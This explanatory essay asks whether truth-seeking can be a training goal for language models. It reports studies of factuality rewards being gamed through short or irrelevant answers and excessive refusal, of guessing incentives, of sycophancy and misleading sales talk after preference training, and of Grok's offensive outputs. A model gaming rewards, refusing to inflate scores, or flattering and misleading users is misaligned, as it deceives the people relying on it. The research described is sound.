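# Can truth-seeking be specified as a training goal for language models?

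## What would it mean to train a language model to seek the truth?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it. People now ask these models questions they once took to a reference book or a doctor, so it matters whether the answers are right. Several AI developers, the US government and many alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend) say they want models that not only give right answers but also seek the truth.

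"Seeking the truth" is clear enough when it describes a person, but a developer who wants to train a model to do it needs a more exact definition. Each step of training scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those that score higher. The developer therefore has the difficult task of finding a scoring method that favours truth-seeking over the many behaviours that only resemble it.

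### How developers make a model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers set these weights.

In pre-training, the model processes an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that the fragment that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The resulting base model has picked up a great many facts, because facts help to predict text. But pre-training scores the model only on how well it predicts the text, whether the text is true or false.

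Preference training usually follows. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. They can't rate as many answers as training requires, so developers typically train a second model to predict which answers raters would prefer. This model gives each answer a score that stands for a rater's approval, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

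Developers also use reinforcement learning with an automatic check instead of a rater, mostly for mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. The model writes several answers to one question, and the software scores each one. In a common version of the method, the algorithm then makes each answer more or less probable in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable, and doesn't adjust the other two. The developer's wishes affect this calculation only through the score.

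### Truthful, honest, calibrated, truth-seeking

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, uses an imaginary case to distinguish some of these words. It is 1543, and Copernicus has just published his book arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. Someone asks LatGPT, a Latin-speaking model trained on vast amounts of church text, whether Copernicus is right. (The story departs from history, since Rome did not act against the book until 1616.) The post describes three ways LatGPT might reason in private and then reply.

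- LatGPT reasons that the theory is probably correct, but that the person asking is a clergyman who would be angry to hear it. It replies that heliocentrism is false. This is dishonest.
- LatGPT reasons that the theory contradicts the Pope, concludes that it is false, and replies accordingly. This is honest, since the reply matches the conclusion, but no inquiry has taken place.
- LatGPT notices the conflict with the Pope, judges that astronomical observations are a more reliable source than he is, and replies that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts observations still to come. This is honest and truth-seeking.

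The reply that placates the clergyman is word for word the same as the reply that follows the Pope, so anyone who scores only the reply has to give both the same mark. In 1543, an examiner whose answer sheet came from the same church texts would have given both full marks and taken points off the reply that came from investigating the question.

The difference between truthful and honest is old, and Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote it out in logic for the case of machines. For any statement S:

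- a truthful system states S only if S is true;
- an honest system states S only if it believes S;
- an undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. LatGPT is honest but deluded when it follows the Pope. When it placates the clergyman, it internally leans toward the correct view but is neither honest nor truthful.

Evans and colleagues note that a system with no beliefs that never says anything satisfies all three definitions. They also note that if training rewards both honesty and some false statement, a system earns both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. Partly for that reason, they prefer truthfulness as a standard. They also prefer it because one can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, while checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes.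 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges the same difficulty. Researchers can sometimes read from a model's internals what it takes to be true, but where they cannot, they have no working definition of honesty.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, observes that truthfulness may be too much to ask of any agent with limited knowledge, but that such an agent can always be honest. Both points seem right. However, although honesty is easier for a model to achieve than truthfulness, it is harder for anyone else to verify.

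We can discuss a model's beliefs without making claims about its inner state if we work with expressed belief, the probability that the model states or that a reader would infer from its text. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures expressed belief by having a separate model read the text and rate the confidence it conveys from 0 to 1.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true. This is worth having, but a model can have it without inquiring into anything. Suppose LatGPT gave a 10% chance to every theory that contradicted the Church, and one in ten of those theories later turned out to be right. It would be perfectly calibrated on those theories without ever having consulted an observation.

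A truth-seeking model forms and revises its beliefs in ways that tend to bring them closer to the truth, including when that means rejecting what training made it assume. The LatGPT post emphasises this ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs that training left in the weights. Because a model that challenged every belief on every occasion would be useless, the post adds that the changes must be towards the truth. Applying that qualifier requires a way to recognise truth. The post considers predictive power, agreement with some underlying reality, and survival of attempts at refutation, but describes all three as hard to turn into something a training run could compute at scale. It instead lists seven things that truth-seeking is not, such as parroting common wisdom, and tests for those. He and colleagues, who describe truth-seeking as weighing evidence and making new discoveries,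 also doubt that a single metric could capture it.

### Three things "specify" can mean

Some disagreement over whether truth-seeking can be specified comes from people using the word "specify" for tasks of very different difficulty.

The easiest way is to describe the behaviour one wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks that Claude sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. (The document calls this being "truthful", though by the definitions above it is honesty.) It also asks that Claude's confidence follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where official scientific or government bodies take another position. A thoughtful reader could use this description to recognise many violations, but nobody could compute a score from it as it stands.

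Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, written while he was working at OpenAI, sketched a target for truthfulness that could be measured in a model's output. It uses Evans and colleagues' concept of a negligent falsehood, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Hilton wanted 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use to be free of negligent falsehoods. He also wanted 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system to fail to elicit one within ten messages, though he called both numbers indicative. He said that the available criteria for judging a model's behaviour, for instance on controversial questions, were not yet precise enough to serve as training objectives.

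Unlike a measure, a training signal must still produce the wanted behaviour after an algorithm has pushed a model hard towards high scores. Among ordinary answers, the ones that score well may nearly all be good, but training also explores much odder answers and reinforces every kind that scores well, good or bad. Using a measure as a training signal is technically easy. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, which presents the software behind the LatGPT study, lists a set of measures and offers the same ones as rewards. That doesn't show that the measures stay reliable when a model is trained on them. The LatGPT post found that a carefully built AI judge agreed fairly well with human judges on some failures of truth-seeking, but notes that the agreement might not hold under optimisation.

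A goal can be clear in words and still fail as a training signal. For example, we might want a model to state true facts when it answers an open question at length. Programs such as VeriScore provide a reasonable measure of this. They split an answer into separate claims, search the web for evidence on each, and have a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. If F of the T claims are supported, the answer's factual precision is F/T.

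In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for factuality alone, and it learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. This happened because the score was the share of claims that were correct. An answer with a single correct claim scores 1, while one that gets 45 of 50 claims right scores 0.9, though most readers would learn far more from it.

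A model rewarded for both precision and detail can still score well by giving irrelevant facts. In one of Chen and colleagues' early experiments, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article would score very well on precision and detail together.

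Their repaired reward adds up three terms:

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second rewards each additional true fact, but by a diminishing amount. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, and is meant to catch irrelevant answers. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count. With this reward, Chen and colleagues report that the rate of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, while answers became 23% more detailed and no less helpful.

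This apparent success has not held up well so far. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods of training for factuality, including this one, and applied each to the same small model. Except for two results on long answers, none of the methods did significantly better than the original model on a common set of four tests. With the method of Chen and colleagues, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the question, and the factual part of the reward counts such claims as successes. Amatya and colleagues ran only a tenth of the original training steps for this method, so they have not shown that the full recipe fails. They did find that the measure itself is unreliable, because changing the source of evidence or the judging model moved the scores more than any of the training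 methods did.

Another of the five methods rewards a model more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. The version its developers released declines most of the questions on a standard test of short factual answers, and its score rises because the metric excludes refusals. This is a mild form of the silent system that Evans and colleagues warned about.

No one had misdescribed the goal in any of this. The instruction to state true facts leaves out that the facts should answer the question because people understand this without being told, but a training signal has to include it in the score.

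### Where no answer key exists

Facts about a person such as Leon Wildes can be looked up. For some subjects, developers have an answer key: answers known to be right, or outcomes that later become known. Mathematics is the best case, and the LatGPT post accepts that progress towards the truth is easy to recognise there. But it says truth-seeking matters most in other subjects, such as philosophy and conceptual alignment research. One question in conceptual alignment research is what it would mean for a system more capable than its overseers to remain under their control, which nobody can yet settle by experiment. *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, the introduction to the same series of posts, says current models can do mathematics, programming and literature review but not good philosophy or good theoretical work on alignment.

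Without an answer key to expose the error, as checking would for a mistaken proof, a mistaken but persuasive argument about consciousness can stand for a long time. Human raters are also least able to judge answers to the questions where people most want a model's help. Evans and colleagues compare the eventual position of human judges to that of a hunter-gatherer asked to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

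Developers could still write an answer key from whatever the authorities of the day hold to be true. LatGPT is a reasonable example of what would result. Evans and colleagues also worry that fixing one mechanism as the arbiter of truth, whether through political capture or by accident, could stop people from finding out that it was wrong.

If a developer cannot reward a belief for being right, they can instead reward how the model reached it, and the choice of method then matters a great deal. First-principles reasoning means deducing a conclusion from a few premises taken as basic, without relying on what others have concluded. Evidence-weighing means changing one's confidence in a claim according to how much better it explains the observations than its rivals do. Consensus tracking means adopting the view that most of the relevant experts hold.

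## Why does ordinary training favour plausible and agreeable answers?

Text prediction rewards whatever resembles the training text, and preference training rewards whatever raters like. Among the usual stages of training, only the automatic checks for mathematics and programming compare an answer with something known to be right. True answers often resemble the training text and please raters, which is partly why models are right as often as they are, but false answers sometimes do both just as well or better.

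### What text prediction filters out

The internet is full of contradictions, yet models that learn from it tend to favour the correct answer. One hopeful explanation is that truth is easier to compress, and therefore to predict, than error. Correct solutions to a kind of problem all follow from the same few rules, whereas mistakes arise in many unrelated ways. A model with limited capacity might therefore do best by learning the rules and ignoring the mistakes.

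Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so frequency can't explain a preference for either. The errors are random in one version of the corpus and coherent in another, meaning that a single false rule produces all the errors for a given type of problem.

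The usual way to test such a model is to take the correct solution and one wrong one and see which the model finds more probable. This flatters the model. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer beats any single wrong one by ten to one, although the model puts as much probability on error as on truth. Krestnikov therefore added up every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

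share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 0.5 on this measure, however many wrong answers there are.

With random errors, the biggest model in the main experiment (86 million weights) preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of paired comparisons, but its share was only 59.0%. Smaller models trained on the same corpus showed no preference for the truth by this measure. With coherent errors, the share stayed near or slightly below half at every model size.

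The first version of the paper, from March 2026, credited these results to compression, an explanation Krestnikov has since withdrawn. The main evidence for it had been that replacing one false rule with two raised the paired score from 47% to 79%, but the share barely changed (47.9% and 47.8%). The share also didn't rise when the false rule took longer to describe, although it should have risen if models filtered out whatever compresses badly.

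The correct answer's share did depend on whether the model could predict the error. In models with roughly 0.4 to 3 billion weights, the share was about 55% when the wrong answers were random and about 44% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. Even then, the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer the digit indicated, and the fall may partly reflect lower confidence rather than a shift towards the false system.

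Prediction seems to give modest protection against scattered mistakes and little or none against a consistent falsehood, although one single-rule error did lose out to the truth, for reasons Krestnikov cannot explain. If errors are consistent, their frequency can decide which answer the model prefers. When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the model preferred the false system in 90% of pairs. These are small models on artificial problems, but the result fits the story of LatGPT rather well. Its church texts all shared a worked-out system of astronomy, so learning to predict them would not have steered the model away from it.

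Even a model trained only on true statements would produce some false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. No pattern links names to birthdays, so a model cannot infer a date it has not learned, but it can still learn what a birthday looks like and produce one.

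Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors by comparing writing with sorting. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort valid statements from false ones by accepting those above a certain probability and rejecting the rest. If the model sorts badly, it must also write falsehoods, at a rate at least roughly twice its sorting error. For arbitrary facts, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound would not constrain a model that always replied "I don't know", but such a model would be very bad at predicting text, which is the only thing this stage rewards.

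### What right-or-wrong marking rewards

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365.

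They compare two models with the same knowledge. Model A admits when it is unsure, and Model B always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the others has a one in three chance of being right. Model A scores 70 and states nothing false, while Model B scores 80 and states 20 falsehoods. A developer who chooses between training recipes by benchmark score will keep the one that produced Model B.

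The same marking scheme encourages guessing more directly when it serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. If wrong answers and refusals both score zero, only a lucky guess scores above average, so the algorithm makes guessing more probable.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again attribute hallucinations to both text prediction and accuracy-based evaluation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work for *Nature*. Deducting points for wrong answers would change the expected score from guessing, though someone has to decide how many points to deduct. OpenAI, where Kalai works, adds in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

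I would expect better marking to help, but benchmarks are not the only source of the pressure to guess.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that human raters also push training toward plausible answers, because they tend to give lower scores to replies that admit uncertainty and higher scores to those that sound complete. The essay offers no new data, but experiments have examined what happens when training rewards replies that satisfy the reader.

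### What preference training rewards

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who do not care what the truth is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied his idea of bullshit to language models in *Machine Bullshit* and looked for it in a simulated shop.

A model played a shop assistant. The customer could see the prices of three products and asked which of them had some feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant could see the specifications. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, for 3,600 in total. The specifications listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or didn't mention it. The researchers compared models before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A separate language model judged whether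 each reply claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

These are the results for the larger of the two models, Llama-3-8b:

| Feature in the specifications | Replies claiming it, before training | Replies claiming it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three conditions were equally common, we can calculate how often the assistant was right when it told a customer that the product had the feature. It was right 73% of the time before training and only 39% afterwards. An assistant that always said yes would have been right 33% of the time.

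Liang and colleagues summarise the change with Cramér's V, a measure of association that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. The association between what the specifications gave and what the model claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269, while more than 80% of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating.

Many of the new replies avoided outright falsehood. In one scenario, the specifications left out the screen type of two televisions. Before training, the model told the customer this and offered to look for other options. After training, it said the two sets might have deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. Literally true statements that mislead, which philosophers call paltering, became much more common and nearly twice as harmful to customers, judged by what people bought.

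This is strong evidence that rewarding satisfaction can detach a model's claims from the facts. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, because both models tested were small and the reward was unusually narrow. Any preference training risks rewarding wrong answers that persuade raters, but most developers also reward other things.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied sycophancy, the habit of shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. They used three families of small open models, trained with more ordinary recipes, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, comes between pre-training and preference training. In that stage, the model learns to imitate example replies to prompts.

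Three tests measured sycophancy by checking whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it, sides with the user's stated opinions, or is too validating when it gives personal advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model family, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

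The result undermines the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training. Even if a developer replaced every human rater with a perfect judge, training would still start from a model that had learned to agree with people by imitating example replies. Human raters may still contribute to the problem, though. Many of the example replies were written by larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so they may reflect raters' tastes. In all three families, the replies that the preference data favoured also scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the replies it rejected.

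### Warmth and agreement

Imitating a friendly tone may be enough to make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote language models' replies from real conversations with people to be warmer, while aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

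The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average than those of the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. When a user who was feeling down told one warm model that the Earth was flat, it sympathised and agreed. The warm models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests mostly did not fall. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style, and these did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors.

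Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the experiment with 15,870 conversations instead of 1,617 and added a version that left the original replies unchanged. Models trained on these unchanged replies lost about as much accuracy as the warm models, and sometimes more. They attribute the losses to the mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests.

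The two controls gave conflicting results about warmth, and the studies differ too much to tell which is right. But both studies found that models became less accurate after training on replies that nobody had chosen for being false, so training can reduce accuracy simply because it is aimed at something else.

Newer and much more capable models still defer to users, to very different degrees. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions with a suggestion that contradicted the answer the model would otherwise give. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%.

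Those figures measure more than sycophancy, because half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 was also harder to correct. It adopted only 27% of suggestions from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Instructions to be less sycophantic lowered both kinds of deference. A developer who rewarded only a low sycophancy score could therefore end up with a model that is merely stubborn.

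No single figure describes how sycophantic current models are. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when users phrase their view as a question instead of an assertion. Personal advice often has no answer key, but researchers can compare models with people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

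### Losing track of the truth, or ceasing to report it

When training makes a model's answers worse, the model may have lost track of the truth, or it may have stopped reporting it. In the simulated shop, the specifications were in front of the model throughout, so it had not lost the information. Liang and colleagues also asked the model about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and treated the probability it gave as its belief. They then compared these probabilities with its claims to customers, using what they call the Bullshit Index:

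index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability and the claim. The index is near 0 when claims follow the probabilities closely (or reliably reverse them, as a consistent liar's would) and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after preference training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

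However, the "belief" here is itself an output of the model, given in answer to a different kind of question. The experiment establishes that the model's exam answers differed from its sales talk, which is enough to show that the training had not erased the information.

Sycophancy about facts is harder to classify. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three small models on questions that each model answered correctly until the user added something like "I believe the answer is (B)". A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and components called attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another. The researchers copied internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. This showed where the opinion took effect.

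In the Llama model, the user's opinion began to have an effect at about layer 12, and the model started to retrieve an answer only after layer 16. The opinion therefore changed which answer the model retrieved, even though the model could find the right one without it. When the researchers disabled a small set of attention heads that carried the opinion, most of the sycophancy disappeared, and accuracy on plain questions hardly fell.

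A bare "Are you sure?", which names no alternative, engages a largely different set of attention heads. Several of these strongly encode the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This looks more like a case where the model still represents the correct answer but doesn't report it.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer to users to please them. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and that its score depended only on being correct. The user's false suggestion had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers suggest that models treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight. In two small open models, removing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

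A reward for honesty, if someone could measure it, would not fix all of these problems. It would penalise the shop assistant, whose claims no longer matched its own exam answers. It might do nothing about a model that gives a user's opinion too much weight, since that model may report the answer it arrived at. It would also not correct a consistent falsehood from the training text, because a model can repeat it honestly.

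## How have companies and governments written truth-seeking into their rules?

Ordinary training isn't designed to make models truthful, so several organisations have written truth-seeking into their rules. Elon Musk's company xAI has done this for its chatbot Grok, OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, and the US government for the models it buys. Enforcing such a rule, or training a model on it, requires knowing what evidence would show that a model had broken it.

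### Musk's safety argument

In April 2023 Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he intended to build "a maximum truth-seeking AI", according to the encyclopedia entry *Grok (chatbot)*. He initially called it TruthGPT, and it became Grok.

Musk also presented truth-seeking as a way to make AI safe. Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes and replies to his argument. Musk reasoned that a maximally curious AI would want to understand the universe, and would be on humanity's side because humanity is one of the more interesting things in it. He thought this was better than programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that a model taught a moral code might end up following the opposite one.

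Alexander likes the spirit of the plan but thinks it would be bad if it worked. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but they usually harm the flies they study. An AI that found people interesting might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn all it wanted to know about human happiness and turn to something else.

He also thinks the plan wouldn't work, because reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for acting curious, and it learns to search for lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that most easily by emptying the solar system.

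Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders, because its makers could order it to be curious and later order it to stop, whereas an AI built to be curious above all might not stop when told to. He sees little evidence that models trained to behave one way flip to the opposite behavior, and points out that a curious AI would be just as likely to flip as an obedient one.

The fruit-fly objection seems to rule out curiosity as a complete safety plan. It is weaker against truth-seeking in the sense of forming accurate beliefs, which gives an AI no particular reason to experiment on people. But that goal gives an AI no reason to protect people either, because how it uses true beliefs depends on its other goals.

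### What xAI told Grok

xAI stated its aim most visibly in Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer puts ahead of a user's message. In its May 2025 prompt for the version of Grok that answers posts on Musk's social network X, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to stick only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", as quoted in the news report *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

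In early July, according to Fortune (2025), xAI went further and instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic comments and invoking Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed. It blamed three other lines, which Willison (2025), a software developer who follows system prompts closely, reproduced. They told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. If xAI was right, much of the trouble came from instructions about manner, and Grok was partly mirroring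 hateful posts. That would make the episode a crude relative of sycophancy.

Willison also noticed that the line about not fearing to offend was not in any version of the prompts xAI had published, so outsiders who checked Grok's behaviour against those prompts had been using the wrong text.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an If Anyone Builds It supplement to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, treats the episode as confirmation that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a few lines of a system prompt, which is much easier to change than a trained goal. The episode does show, on a small scale, how far behaviour can depart from what the writer of an instruction intended.

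No evidence could have substantiated Grok's worst posts, so they clearly violated the July instructions. Other violations are hard to identify because xAI set no standard for when a claim counts as substantiated. Two people who trust different newspapers would disagree about whether many of Grok's other claims were substantiated.

Comparing a model's answers before and after a change to its instructions can get around part of this difficulty. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper tested Grok as xAI revised its instructions. By 11 July, the updates had pushed Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions, although its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. After one change, Grok answered that data since 2016 associated the left with more violent incidents. The record of political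 violence hardly changed in those few days. If two versions of Grok gave contradictory answers about it, at least one answer reflected the instructions rather than the evidence, and we can tell this without knowing which answer was right.

Grok 4, which xAI released that month, searched for Musk's views when a user asked it "What do you think?" It had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that since xAI had made it, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. xAI conceded that this was not right for a truth-seeking AI, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Grok 4 had no surname, so it had also searched the web for one and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

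xAI's remedy, as Willison reported, was an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone who can read the model's searches can observe one kind of breach, a query for Musk's opinions. A model that had absorbed those opinions in training would leave no such trace.

Another revision that month told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and not simply echo consensus views, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Both changes favour the model's own reasoning over established opinion, which is an improvement only if that reasoning is good.

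It has since become harder to learn what instructions Grok runs under. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. By about April 2026, Willison (2026) was describing Anthropic as the only major developer that publishes the prompts for its chat products. If both were correct, xAI stopped publishing its prompts between those dates.

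### Rewriting the training text

Musk came to think that the problems came from the underlying model rather than the system prompt. In June 2025 he announced that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then train a new model on the result.

This plan would use one model's judgement to decide what the next model is taught. Grok would leave in any errors it couldn't recognise and remove any truths it mistook for errors. Krestnikov's experiments suggest a further danger, because his small models could favour the truth over scattered errors but mostly not over a consistent falsehood. If a single author rewrote the corpus, its errors would probably be more consistent than those in the original, and the next model would see fewer signs that anyone disagreed with them.

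In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with articles written by Grok. It gives some idea of what such a rewriting might produce. Musk promised that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", as quoted in *Elon Musk's latest move*, an article from EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. If accuracy means a low error rate, this promise can be tested. If one in 100 claims on Wikipedia were wrong, an encyclopedia that was more accurate by even two orders of magnitude would get only one in 10,000 wrong.

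Testing this would require sampling claims from both encyclopedias and checking them. The available comparisons mostly cover style and sources. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages with their Grokipedia counterparts. Many articles closely resembled each other, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* uses data from Hal Triedman, a Cornell Tech researcher who collected 99.8% of Grokipedia's articles within days of the launch.

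These findings don't amount to an error rate, because a disreputable source can still be right about a particular fact. A citation can also fail to support its claim. In one entry PolitiFact examined, on the Canadian singer Feist, Grokipedia copied Wikipedia's text and added that her father had died in May 2021, citing a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. The claim may still be true, but a source from 2017 can't support it. According to EDMO's summary of research from the first two months, Grokipedia relied heavily on Wikipedia and contained numerous factual errors where it departed from Wikipedia's text. This is poor evidence for Musk's promise, although xAI has since revised the encyclopedia.

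### The government's definition

Two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Under the truth-seeking principle, models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

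The order defines truth-seeking mostly as truthfulness, with some calibration added. Some breaches would be obvious, such as the one the order cites, an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But a strict reading would also exclude every model on the market, since all of them sometimes state falsehoods. On disputed questions, whether a model is in breach would depend on which information counts as reliable, and the order does not specify this.

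The White House told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out such orders, to allow for technical limitations and avoid prescribing too much. The result was OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo that requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- a policy on acceptable uses
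- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and some test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more, including system prompts, bias test results, and benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy. But OMB set no minimum score, so the easiest breach to observe is a missing document. An agency that finds untruthful answers can ask the vendor to correct them and end the contract if the vendor refuses. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

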